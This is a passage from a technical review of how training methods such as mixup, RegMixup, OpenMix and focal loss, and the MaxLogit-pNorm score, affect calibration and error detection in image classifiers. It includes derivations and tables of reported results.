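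## Mixup and its mixed labels

Mixup trains a network on blends of two images. The training code takes images $x_i$ and $x_j$ with one-hot labels $y_i$ and $y_j$, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j.$$

Suppose the first image shows a cat, the second a dog, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel whose brightness is 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image has a brightness of 170 in the blend. The blended image looks like a cat with a faint dog laid over it, and its label is 0.7 "cat" and 0.3 "dog". If both images showed cats, the label would still be one-hot.

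The weight is drawn from a Beta($a$, $a$) distribution, where $a$ sets the strength of the mixing. With $a = 1$, all weights are equally likely, and the more visible image has an average weight of 0.75. With $a = 0.2$, the value in Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, most weights lie near 0 or 1 and this average is 0.90. With $a = 10$, most weights lie near 0.5 and the average is 0.59.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image over another instead of blending their pixels. It still mixes the labels, weighting each by its image's share of the area. If a patch from the dog picture covers 30% of the cat picture, the label is again 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

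### Better calibrated, but harder to calibrate further

Mixup's reputation for good calibration goes back to *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), which also observed that mixing the inputs alone did not bring the same benefit and that the softened labels contributed substantially. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found cases in which mixup made calibration worse. *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) later proved that mixup improves calibration in certain high-dimensional models.

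Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, traced much of this disagreement to the strength of mixing. They trained four residual networks on each of four image datasets with $a$ at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Mixup had a lower ECE than ordinary training in nearly 60% of the 48 comparisons. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, ECE fell from 3.78% to 2.55% at $a = 0.1$ but rose to 10.5% at $a = 1$, where the network was underconfident.

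After temperature scaling of every network, the mixup networks were worse calibrated than the baseline in about 82% of cases. On Tiny-ImageNet, mixup at $a = 1$ lowered ResNet110's ECE from 20.7% to 4.98% before scaling, but after scaling the ordinary network had an ECE of 1.36% and the mixup network 2.26%. The exceptions were mostly on CIFAR-100, where all four networks trained with the mildest mixing were still better calibrated than the baseline.

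These results suggest that mixup distorts confidence in a way that simple rescaling can't undo. They don't measure error detection, since a network could rank its predictions perfectly and still have confidences that no single temperature can calibrate.

### Which half of mixup does the damage?

Wang and colleagues tested the two halves of mixup separately by training variants that mix only the images or only the labels. The table gives the average change from ordinary training across the four networks, in percentage points. ECE is measured after temperature scaling, and an increase means worse calibration.

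| Variant | Image | Label | ECE, CIFAR-10 | ECE, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup ($a = 1$) | blended | mixed | +0.13 | +0.10 | +1.53 | +3.55 |
| Labels only | clean | mixed | +0.78 | +1.56 | −0.21 | +1.50 |
| Inputs only | blended | one-hot | −0.21 | −0.53 | +0.64 | +0.18 |
| Same class only | blended within a class | one-hot | −0.11 | −0.69 | +0.08 | −1.12 |

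Both variants with one-hot labels are easier to calibrate than the baseline on these datasets, although on Tiny-ImageNet they are slightly worse. Mixing only the labels is much more harmful than mixup itself. Wang and colleagues conclude that the mixed labels cause the problem by penalising confidence. They support this with a decomposition of mixup into a fixed part and random noise with a mean of zero. If $\bar\lambda$ is the average weight of the more visible image and $\bar y$ the average label over the training set, the fixed part of the label is

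$$y_i' = \bar{y} + \bar\lambda\,(y_i - \bar{y}).$$

When all classes are equally common, this is label smoothing with strength $1-\bar\lambda$. But label smoothing can't fully explain mixup's effect on the ranking. At $a = 0.2$ the equivalent strength is about 0.10, nearly twice the 0.056 that Zhu and colleagues used for label smoothing, yet in their CIFAR-10 experiments mixup harmed the ranking less than label smoothing did on all six networks.

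A likely reason is that in mixup the image contains evidence for the soft label. The blend shows a faint dog, and the label gives the dog a small share. In the labels-only variant, as in label smoothing, the image shows only a cat, and nothing in it explains why the cat's label is 0.7 instead of 1. The table is consistent with this explanation, since the same mixed labels do far less harm when the images are mixed to match.

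Wang and colleagues also propose a fix that keeps the blended images but replaces the soft labels with one-hot labels. They mix the same pair of images twice, for example giving the first image a weight of 0.8 in one blend and 0.2 in the other. If the network's outputs mix in the same proportions as its inputs, subtracting a quarter of the second output from the first leaves 0.75 times the output for the first image alone. The network can then train on that result with the first image's one-hot label. The best version of this method raised average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.38 points, almost as much as mixup, and lowered ECE after scaling by 0.53 points. It would be a good candidate for a test of error detection, but Wang and colleagues evaluated only its accuracy and calibration.

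### Low confidence and unnatural images

Zhu and colleagues attribute the poorer ranking to a general fall in confidence, which mixup does cause. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) found markedly lower confidence in WideResNets trained with mixup on CIFAR-100 than in ordinary ones. In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out that a mixup network almost never trains on an unmixed image, so it learns to predict softened labels for every image.

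They showed this with a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They chose 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, blended each pair at 20 evenly spaced weights, and measured the entropy of the network's output. After ordinary training, entropy was low for nearly all the blends, even those halfway between two classes. After mixup training, it was higher at almost every weight, including weights that left one image nearly unchanged.

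As with label smoothing, a uniform fall in confidence would not change the order of predictions. There is even reason to expect mixup to improve the order. *Pushing Boundaries* (2024) describes $\lambda$ as a gauge of the network's confidence, with confidence and accuracy both falling towards the middle of the range. If doubtful test images produced features like those of an even blend, errors would be concentrated at low confidence, which would make them easier to detect.

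It is doubtful that real images behave this way. *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues that pixel blends differ so much from real photographs that the calibration a network learns from them transfers poorly. For example, a network that has learned to lower its confidence when it detects two overlaid images may not lower it for a single blurred photograph of a fox that might be a dog. This could explain why mixup fails to improve the ranking, but it explains less convincingly why the ranking gets worse. Wang and colleagues' inputs-only variant trains on the same unnatural images, yet its calibration after scaling was better than the baseline's on three of their four datasets.

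### The gradient from a mixed label

The following calculation extends Xia and colleagues' gradient argument for label smoothing to mixup, which they left for future work.

Let $d$ be the dominant class in a blend, with weight $\lambda$ above a half, and let $p$ be the partner's class. The cross-entropy gradient on each logit $z_k$ is the softmax output minus the label, $\sigma_k - \tilde{y}_k$. Now suppose that the network trained on the same blend with a one-hot label for the dominant class. The softmax output is the same in both cases and cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other:

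$$\frac{\partial(\mathcal{L}_{\text{mixed}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{dominant}})}{\partial z_k} =
\begin{cases}
+(1-\lambda) & \text{if } k = d,\\
-(1-\lambda) & \text{if } k = p,\\
0 & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}$$

The mixed label therefore pushes the dominant class's logit down by $1-\lambda$ and the partner's up by the same amount, leaving the logits of other classes unchanged. Mixing adds a penalty of $(1-\lambda)(z_d - z_p)$ to the loss. The penalty in label smoothing has the mean logit in place of the partner's logit $z_p$.

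The effect on confidence depends on which class the network predicts. In the blend of cat and dog with $\lambda = 0.7$, if the predicted class has a logit of 4 and the other two classes have 1 and 0, MSP is 0.936. If the network predicts "cat" and "dog" has the logit of 1, one step of size 1 against the extra gradient lowers MSP to 0.897. If it predicts "dog" and "cat" has the logit of 1, the same step raises MSP to 0.961. If it predicts a third class, the max logit doesn't move. Relative to training on the dominant label, mixing lowers confidence in predictions that match that label and raises it in some that don't. With label smoothing at 0.1, the push on a wrong prediction was only 0.0001, so in theory the imbalance is much larger with mixup.

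There are two reasons for caution. First, a prediction of "dog" is not simply an error when the image is 30% dog, and a network that matched the mixed labels would be right about the blends. Second, test images are clean. The push shrinks to zero as $\lambda$ approaches 1, so a network that responds to the visible amount of mixing could lower its confidence on blends without lowering it on clean images. The harm would carry over to clean images only if the network can't fully distinguish them from blends, which nobody has shown.

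One way to look for the effect in a mixup network would be to apply Xia and colleagues' comparison of max logits at equal MSP, but no such test seems to have been published. The variants below provide less direct evidence because they train on clean images and labels as well as mixed ones.

### RegMixup: clean images alongside the blends

RegMixup adds the mixup loss to the ordinary loss on a clean image:

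$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(x_i, y_i) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(\tilde{x}, \tilde{y}).$$

Pinto and colleagues found that results depended little on $\eta$ and set it to 1. Including clean images also allows much stronger mixing. With ordinary mixup, the $a$ chosen by validation is usually about 0.2, because heavier blends differ too much from the test images. With RegMixup it was 10 or 20, which makes most blends close to half and half. In the entropy experiment, RegMixup's output had low entropy near clean images and high entropy between them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 96.14% with ordinary training to 97.01% with mixup and 97.46% with RegMixup.

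*RankMixup* (2023) trains the network to be more confident on a clean image than on a blend, and less confident as the mixing gets heavier. The method is meant to improve calibration, and it enforces an order between easy and hard inputs rather than between correct and wrong predictions.

Li and colleagues ran the most direct recent test of error detection, comparing training methods that include mixup, RegMixup, CutMix and the SURE recipe. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times with each method, and fine-tuned a large pretrained vision transformer, DINOv3 ViT-L/16, on ImageNet for 20 epochs. They used MSP as the confidence score. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000 and adds NAURC, calculated from the published AURC and accuracy.

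| Training | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AURC | NAURC (arithmetic) | ImageNet accuracy | AURC | NAURC (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.32% | 61.64 | 0.170 | 86.89% | 28.28 | 0.158 |
| Mixup | 78.47% | 57.15 | 0.169 | 87.01% | 29.91 | 0.174 |
| RegMixup | 79.35% | 51.71 | 0.157 | 87.07% | 28.26 | 0.162 |
| CutMix | 77.81% | 68.68 | 0.215 | 87.12% | 27.93 | 0.160 |
| PixMix | 77.20% | 60.02 | 0.159 | 87.32% | 27.13 | 0.158 |
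| SURE | 80.55% | 44.59 | 0.140 | 87.94% | 24.30 | 0.148 |

On CIFAR-100, mixup improves AURC but leaves NAURC unchanged, so the whole gain comes from fewer errors. In Zhu and colleagues' ResNet110 runs on the same dataset, by contrast, mixup worsened the ranking. On ImageNet, mixup worsens both measures although accuracy rises slightly. The gap of 0.016 is only weak evidence of harm, because Li and colleagues give no spread between runs for ImageNet, and fine-tuning a pretrained network at a very low learning rate probably limits how much any training method can change the ranking.

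These effects can be unstable. With CutMix, AURC on CIFAR-100 is 7.04 higher than the baseline's, but the standard deviation over three runs is 7.06. On ImageNet, models trained with CutMix rank predictions about as well as models trained the ordinary way.

RegMixup ranks its predictions slightly better than the baseline on CIFAR-100 and almost as well on ImageNet, and it beats mixup on both. This counts against the simplest version of the gradient argument, in which the push on the dominant logit carries over in full from blends to clean images. Li and colleagues used $a = 10$ for the blends in their own recipe, following the original RegMixup setting. At that strength the average push is about 0.41, four times the 0.10 of mixup at $a = 0.2$, so RegMixup should rank its predictions much worse than mixup if that version were right. It seems more likely that mixed labels do harm when they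 are nearly the only labels the network gets, and that one-hot labels on clean images counteract them. But RegMixup both adds clean images and changes the strength of mixing, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

PixMix mixes each training image with textures and keeps the original label, and its NAURC is no worse than the baseline's on either dataset. This result, like that of Wang and colleagues' inputs-only variant, suggests that blending images does little harm to the ranking when the labels are not mixed.

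### SURE and its parts

SURE has the best AURC and NAURC in the table. It combines RegMixup with SAM, SWA, a classifier that compares feature vectors only by direction, and a correctness ranking loss. This loss trains the network to be more confident on images that it has often classified correctly during training.

On CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues removed the special classifier and then the ranking loss as well. AURC went from 44.59 to 44.66 and then to 43.68, and all these differences are within the spread between runs. This left RegMixup with SAM and SWA. RegMixup alone has an AURC of 51.71, so most of the further gain seems to come from SAM and SWA. The same two techniques improved the ranking in FMFP without any mixing.

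SURE therefore shows that a network can train on heavily mixed labels and still rank its predictions well. It does not show that the mixing helps, because Li and colleagues never removed RegMixup from the recipe. Their successor, SURE+, keeps RegMixup and adds a loss on PixMix images with one-hot labels. Adding this loss lowered AURC from 43.29 to 39.44 and raised accuracy from 80.79% to 81.66%.

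### OpenMix: blending with images from outside the classes

*OpenMix* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) blends training images with outliers, which are images that belong to none of the classes. It builds on outlier exposure, an existing method that trains a network to give every outlier equal probabilities for all classes. With 300,000 random images as outliers, outlier exposure made error detection worse. For a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, AUROC fell from 88.50 to 86.36 and AURC rose from 46.84 to 58.05. For ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, AUROC hardly changed, from 90.13 to 90.02. Zhu and colleagues compare the effect to label smoothing, because outlier exposure also drew the features of each class closer together and lowered confidence in correct predictions.

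OpenMix assigns outliers to an additional "reject" class instead of giving them a uniform label. It also blends each outlier with a training image, because pure outliers look too unlike the images that a network typically gets wrong. A blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier is labeled 0.7 cat and 0.3 reject. The network trains on clean images too. The reject class alone brought little gain, but Zhu and colleagues report that the full method significantly improved error detection without lowering accuracy.

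OpenMix's logit gradients are similar to mixup's. Compared with a one-hot label for "cat", the mixed label still adds a downward push of 0.3 on the cat logit, but the weight removed from "cat" now goes to the reject class instead of a competing real class. This may be part of why OpenMix helps, since a model that misclassifies a clean test image has usually predicted another real class.

However, OpenMix still limits the max logit when the network predicts "cat" but not when it predicts another real class. A method can therefore limit the max logit unevenly on blends and still improve the ranking. OpenMix and RegMixup both train on clean images with one-hot labels, so the lack of such images in ordinary mixup is again a plausible cause of the harm. Training a single network on the same blends, at the same strength, with and without clean images would test this properly.

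### Rejecting images from unknown classes

Many studies of mixup and confidence test a different task, out-of-distribution detection, in which the network should be less confident on images from classes it never trained on. Thulasidasan and colleagues reported that mixup helped with such images, but Pinto and colleagues found the opposite. They trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured how well its confidence separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers. The AUROC fell from 96.00 to 87.53 with mixup, but was 96.72 with RegMixup. Pinto and colleagues attribute the fall to mixup producing high-entropy predictions on all images, which makes known and unknown classes hard to tell apart.

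In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), Choi, Kim and colleagues found that adding mixup to existing detectors did not consistently improve them and could make them worse. But mixup raised the average AUROC from 85.04 to 89.44 for their own method, which measures how far part of the network's output departs from unit length.

These results cannot replace tests of error detection, because different methods often do best on the two tasks. In Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 runs, RegMixup and SURE both lowered AURC on the known classes. But on images very unlike the training data, such as handwritten digits and textures, the AUROC for detecting unknown classes fell from 79.31 with ordinary training to 76.69 with RegMixup and 74.24 with SURE.

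## Focal loss and its distorted probabilities

Focal loss keeps the one-hot labels and changes how much each training example counts. If a network gives the true class a probability of $p$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p)^\gamma \ln p.$$

With $\gamma = 0$, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With $\gamma = 2$, the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ is 0.90 at $p = 0.05$, 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0025 at $p = 0.95$. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

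### From object detection to calibration

Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) introduced the loss in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* to deal with a large excess of easy examples. A one-stage object detector classifies about 100,000 candidate regions in every image, and nearly all of them are background. Suppose that 1,000 background regions each have $p = 0.95$ and one region with an object has $p = 0.5$. Under cross-entropy, the background regions add a total of 51.3 to the loss and the object adds 0.69. Under focal loss with $\gamma = 2$, the background regions add a total of 0.13 and the object adds 0.17, which is more than all the background regions combined. Lin and colleagues found that $\gamma = 2$ worked best for their detector.

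In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) used focal loss for a new purpose, improving calibration. They first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy. The average test loss rose sharply after epoch 150, entirely because the network was growing more confident in its predictions on misclassified images. They argue that cross-entropy keeps falling as the weights grow, even when the network already classifies the training images correctly. Larger weights produce larger logits, which raise confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions.

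Focal loss removes most of this incentive. For a single example, its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$\varphi_\gamma(p) = (1-p)^\gamma - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\ln p.$$

The second term appears because the factor $(1-p)^\gamma$ changes with $p$. For $\gamma = 2$, the multiplier is 0.007 at $p = 0.95$, 0.60 at $p = 0.5$ and 1.22 at $p = 0.1$. It exceeds 1 when $p$ is below about 0.30, where focal loss produces a larger gradient than cross-entropy.

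Mukhoti and colleagues wanted this stronger correction only for very poorly fitted examples, so they set $\gamma$ to 5 where $p$ is below 0.2 and to 3 elsewhere. The schedule lowered the ECE of ResNet-50 from 4.35% to 1.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 15.32% to 1.76% on Tiny-ImageNet, with little change in accuracy. On a two-class task, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, ECE rose from 7.37% to 9.19% with the schedule and to 16.05% with $\gamma$ fixed at 3. The best temperature for the network with fixed $\gamma$ was 0.5, which sharpens the outputs, so that network had been underconfident.

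They also used softmax entropy to separate CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers. With $\gamma = 3$, AUROC rose from 61.71 to 96.74 for ResNet-110, but only from 96.82 to 98.19 for a WideResNet. As with mixup, these results are weak evidence of whether confidence separates correct from incorrect predictions on the classes the model was trained on.

The multiplier does allow a comparison with label smoothing. The table gives the training gradients for the earlier two images with logits of 4, 1 and 0, one classified correctly and the other belonging to the second class (arithmetic). A negative gradient pushes the logit up.

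| Loss | Max logit, correct prediction | True-class logit, wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.064 | −0.953 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | +0.003 | −0.887 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | −0.001 | −1.126 |

Both methods almost stop raising the confidence of the correct prediction. But label smoothing weakens the correction of the error by about 7%, while focal loss strengthens it by 18%. This may be one reason why focal loss does less harm to the ranking, though the difference matters less once the network fits nearly all its training images and has few errors left to correct.

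### The ideal focal-loss model

In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) worked out which predicted probabilities minimise focal loss when labels are uncertain. They analysed an ideal model that minimises the expected loss separately for every input.

Let $q_k$ be the true probability of class $k$ for an input and $\sigma_k$ the model's output. The expected focal loss is

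$$-\sum_k q_k\,(1-\sigma_k)^\gamma \ln \sigma_k.$$

The outputs must sum to one, so at the minimum, moving probability from one class to another cannot lower the loss. This requires $q_k\,\varphi_\gamma(\sigma_k)/\sigma_k$ to be equal for all classes with positive true probability. For cross-entropy, $\varphi_0 = 1$, so $\sigma_k = q_k$. For any positive $\gamma$, the outputs generally differ from the true probabilities.

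Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that the ideal model still orders the classes of a given input correctly, so it picks the most probable class. In the terms of the theory, focal loss is classification-calibrated but not strictly proper. They also prove that solving the condition for $q_k$ recovers the true probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\varphi_\gamma(\sigma_k)}{\sum_j \sigma_j/\varphi_\gamma(\sigma_j)}.$$

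With two classes, $\gamma = 2$ and outputs of 0.70 and 0.30, the ratios $\sigma/\varphi$ are 2.919 and 0.301. The true probability of the first class is therefore $2.919/3.220$, or about 0.91, so an ideal focal-loss model assigns 70% confidence to a prediction that is right about 91% of the time.

In a two-class problem, the ideal model is underconfident except when its top output is 0.5 or 1, which fits the film-review result. With more classes, it is still underconfident when its top output is between 0.5 and 1, but it can be overconfident when there are many classes and the top output is very low.

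Underconfidence alone does not damage the ranking. With two classes, the ideal focal-loss model always gives a higher output when the predicted class has a higher true probability, so it ranks predictions perfectly.

### Two predictions that change places

With more than two classes, the top output also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The order theorem applies only to the classes of a single input, so it does not guarantee the order of different inputs. The following calculation, which is not from Charoenphakdee and colleagues, applies the recovery formula to two inputs in a five-class problem, again with $\gamma = 2$.

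The first input has true probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 and 0. The ideal outputs for the two possible classes are 0.538 and 0.462. The second input has a true probability of 0.62 for the top class and 0.095 for each of the other four. Its ideal outputs are 0.469 for the top class and 0.133 for each of the others. The second prediction is more likely to be right, but its confidence is 0.07 lower, so a system using MSP would reject it first.

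The multiplier $\varphi$ explains the reversal. At the minimum, the true odds between the top class and a rival equal the output odds multiplied by $\varphi(\sigma_{\text{rival}})/\varphi(\sigma_{\text{top}})$. For the first input, that quotient is 1.29, so true odds of 1.5 become output odds of 1.16. For the second, it is 1.85, so true odds of 6.5 become output odds of 3.5, and this larger reduction applies against each of four rivals.

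An ideal model trained with label smoothing would keep the two inputs in order, because its top output depends only on the top class's true probability and increases with it. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and five classes, the inputs get confidences of 0.560 and 0.578.

The size of the possible reversals depends on how confident the predictions are. The next table gives the true probability of a prediction with one rival, and the calculated true probability at which a prediction with four equal rivals gets the same confidence. Any four-rival prediction with a true probability between these two values ranks on the wrong side of the one-rival prediction.

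| True probability, one rival | Ideal output, $\gamma = 2$ | Equal-ranking probability, four rivals | Ideal output, $\gamma = 3$ | Equal-ranking probability, four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.955 | 0.69 | 0.966 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.990 | 0.78 | 0.991 |

The distortion is large for predictions that are right about 60% of the time. When $\gamma = 3$, a four-rival prediction can rank below one that is 20 percentage points less likely to be right. The distortion almost disappears for predictions that are right 99% of the time, so the reversals occur mainly among uncertain predictions, which a cautious system would reject anyway. AURC gives little weight to that part of the ranking.

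### Networks that memorise their labels

The ideal model is a poor description of a large network trained on a small dataset. Each training image usually has a single one-hot label, which a network with enough capacity can memorise. Focal loss on a one-hot label is lowest at $p = 1$, like cross-entropy, so a network that fitted every training label completely would show none of the distortion above.

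Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but they also give an argument that suggests focal loss keeps pushing predictions away from certainty. They prove that focal loss is never less than the cross-entropy loss minus $\gamma$ times the entropy of the output, and conclude that minimising it encourages high entropy. For a one-hot label, only the true class's term in the entropy matters, and the bound becomes $-\ln p + \gamma\,p\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the true class. At $\gamma = 3$ the bound is lowest at $p \approx 0.63$, but the focal loss itself keeps falling until $p = 1$, so the bound is too loose to show where training will end. Their gradient argument, that focal loss has the same minimum as cross-entropy but a much smaller gradient once $p$ is high, is sounder.

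Charoenphakdee and colleagues tested their recovery formula on residual networks with 8 to 110 layers, running each setting ten times. The formula improved the ECE of networks trained with focal loss on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, but worsened the ECE of a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10. The formula can restore the true probabilities only if training has reached the ideal model, and it became less effective when they used a deeper network or cut the training data to a tenth.

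They suggest that on CIFAR-10 some value of $\gamma$ may happen to balance the overconfidence caused by memorising one-hot labels against the underconfidence caused by focal loss. The values that gave the best ECE fit this account. They were 0 for the 8-layer network, 1 for the 20-layer network, 2 for the 110-layer network, and 3 for the 110-layer network with a tenth of the data. On 30 other datasets, focal loss mostly did worse than cross-entropy unless they applied the recovery formula. The good calibration that Mukhoti and colleagues found therefore seems to depend on how much the network overfits, and is not a general property of the loss.

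### AURC as a weighted loss

Focal loss gives confident correct examples the least weight. In *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) argue that good confidence estimates need roughly the reverse. They start from a weighted form of AURC that Zhou and colleagues derived the year before. It gives each prediction the weight $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the prediction's place in the confidence ranking, so more confident predictions get more weight.

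They compare this with inverse focal loss, which Wang, Feng and Zhang proposed in 2021:

$$-(1+p)^\gamma \ln p.$$

Here the weight rises with the true-class probability $p$. At $\gamma = 2$, it goes from 1 when $p$ is near 0 to 4 when $p$ is near 1. When $\gamma$ is above about 3.6, the loss increases with $p$ over part of the range, so training would lower $p$ for some examples.

To train with AURC directly, the group replaced the count of errors with cross-entropy and gave the result and the ordinary average loss equal weight. Ranks change in whole-number steps and have no useful gradient, so the group used SoftRank, a smooth approximation. In a batch of 128 images with exact ranks, the combined weights would range from 0.50 for the least confident prediction to 2.93 for the most confident (calculated for this report).

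The theoretical link between ranking and calibration applies only when a confidence score already separates every correct prediction from every wrong one. Setting the confidence of correct predictions to 1 and of wrong ones to $1/K$ then reduces ECE to the error rate divided by $K$. A perfect ranking therefore makes calibration easy, but this result gives no reason to think that a training method with good calibration will have a good ranking.

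Their main comparison covers four networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one of the four on Tiny-ImageNet, with five runs each. The focal loss uses Mukhoti and colleagues' schedule. Class-wise calibration error measures how well the probabilities of all the classes, and not only the predicted one, match observed frequencies. These are the results for ResNet110, in percent:

| Loss | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Class-wise error, CIFAR-100 |
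|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.56 | 0.275 | 77.21 | 0.098 |
| Focal loss | 94.32 | 0.544 | 71.13 | 0.178 |
| Inverse focal loss | 95.05 | 0.294 | 77.32 | 0.111 |
| Cross-entropy with AURC weights | 94.44 | 0.264 | 77.43 | 0.097 |

Focal loss has the largest calibration error in both settings, and the AURC weights improve slightly on cross-entropy. However, the accuracy of focal loss on CIFAR-100 is suspiciously low, between 6 and 9.5 points below that of cross-entropy on all four networks. Mukhoti and colleagues used the same schedule and found hardly any difference for ResNet-110. In a revised version of the experiments, ResNet-110 is more accurate with focal loss (77.5%) than with cross-entropy (75.3%). The results of the first comparison therefore probably reflect how those focal-loss networks were trained more than the loss itself.

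The revised figures also weaken the case for inverse focal loss. On CIFAR-100, the ECE of ResNet110 is 4.54% with focal loss, 7.25% with cross-entropy and 10.86% with inverse focal loss. On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy has the lowest ECE of the three at 3.00%, and inverse focal loss again has the highest at 4.76%.

In the same version, the group introduced a loss whose weight rises with confidence rank up to a threshold and then stays constant. For ResNet110, the threshold is three quarters of the way up the ranking on CIFAR-10 and four fifths on CIFAR-100. ECE fell to 1.33% on CIFAR-10 and 3.01% on CIFAR-100, compared with 2.36% and 7.94% for the AURC loss, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about two points lower than with cross-entropy. The calibration benefit evidently did not come from giving ever more weight to the most confident predictions.

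### The weight of a confident error

AURC, a standard measure of ranking, resembles inverse focal loss only for correct predictions. Focal loss and its inverse weight each example by the probability of the true class, while AURC weights it by the confidence in the predicted class, and these two probabilities differ when the prediction is wrong. The resemblance is therefore not enough to conclude that focal loss badly damages the ranking, even though focal loss weights correct predictions in nearly the opposite way to AURC.

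This comparison uses three training examples, with $\gamma = 2$ for both focal losses. The model is confident about two of them, which are at the 90th percentile of confidence, and unsure about the third, which is at the 10th (arithmetic).

| Prediction | Confidence | True-class probability | Focal weight | Inverse focal weight | AURC weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, confident | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0025 | 3.80 | 2.30 |
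| Correct, unsure | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 0.11 |
| Wrong, confident | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.30 |

The confident error does the most harm to a confidence ranking. AURC and focal loss both give it a high weight, whereas inverse focal loss gives it almost the lowest weight possible. Focal loss keeps 94% of the example's cross-entropy loss.

When AURC is used as an evaluation measure, correct predictions have zero loss, so only the weights of errors count. The analogy depends on the high weight given to confident correct predictions, which matters only when cross-entropy replaces the error count for training. The AURC loss also differs from both focal losses because its weights depend on the order of the whole batch, so training can lower the loss by moving a badly fitted example down the ranking.

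The analogy is therefore no reason to expect focal loss to rank predictions badly, but it does point to a weakness. Because focal loss produces hardly any gradient on confident correct predictions, training does little to separate a prediction at 0.95 from one at 0.99, and an error on a new image may fall between them.

### How much of the harm the theory explains

In Zhu and colleagues' CIFAR experiments, focal loss lowered AUROC by less than 1.7 points, and the change for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 was too small to detect. These small effects fit the analysis of the ideal model, in which focal loss misranks predictions in problems with many classes, mostly when confidence is low. CIFAR-10 networks are right about 94% of the time and make few low-confidence predictions. The recovery formula also failed for ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the network was far from the ideal model.

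The pattern across networks fits this explanation less well. If overfitting protects a network from the distortion, small networks should have the largest drops. The largest drop overall was for the compact MobileNet-v2, on CIFAR-100, but the largest on CIFAR-10, 1.4 points, was for a WideResNet, which has ample capacity to memorise its labels. Some of these differences are also close to the variation between runs. An analysis of ideal models can't be the main guide to real ones, because it predicts no harm from label smoothing, which in practice does far more harm than focal loss.

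Applying the recovery formula to a network trained with focal loss would test whether the distorted probabilities cause the harm, without any new training. The formula uses all the network's outputs, so with more than two classes it can reorder predictions without changing the predicted classes. If the distortion is the cause, the formula should raise AUROC, even where it makes ECE worse. If AUROC stays the same or falls, the cause must lie in what the network learned, perhaps in the weak training of its confident predictions.

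## Repairing pretrained ImageNet classifiers with logit normalisation

Most people who use an ImageNet classifier download it already trained. They can't change the loss or labels it was trained with, but they can choose how to turn its logits into a confidence score. The choice matters because many accurate classifiers in public repositories are bad at ranking correct predictions above incorrect ones.

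*What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) measured the accuracy, calibration and confidence ranking of 523 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. A group of vision transformers ranked their predictions best. One of them reached 99% accuracy on the images it accepted at 47% coverage, and 95% at 80% coverage. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large convolutional network, could not reach either accuracy level at any coverage.

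Cattelan and Silva chose EfficientNet-V2-XL as their main example because it had the lowest AUROC in that survey. With MSP as the confidence score, its selective risk never falls below about 5%. At low coverage, the risk rises as the threshold gets stricter, so the most confident predictions contain a larger share of errors than the ones just below them. A different score, computed from the same logits, reduces the risk to 2% at a coverage of 55.3% without changing the network or its predictions.

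### How to compute the new score

Cattelan and Silva call their method MaxLogit-pNorm. For one image with logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ and mean logit $\bar z$, the confidence score is

$$s_p(\mathbf{z}) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_{j=1}^{K} |z_j - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}.$$

Someone with a trained classifier and some labelled images that it has not trained on would proceed as follows:

1. Subtract the mean logit from every logit of an image, which centres them on zero.
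2. Compute the p-norm of the centred logits, which is the denominator above.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm. The result is the image's confidence score.
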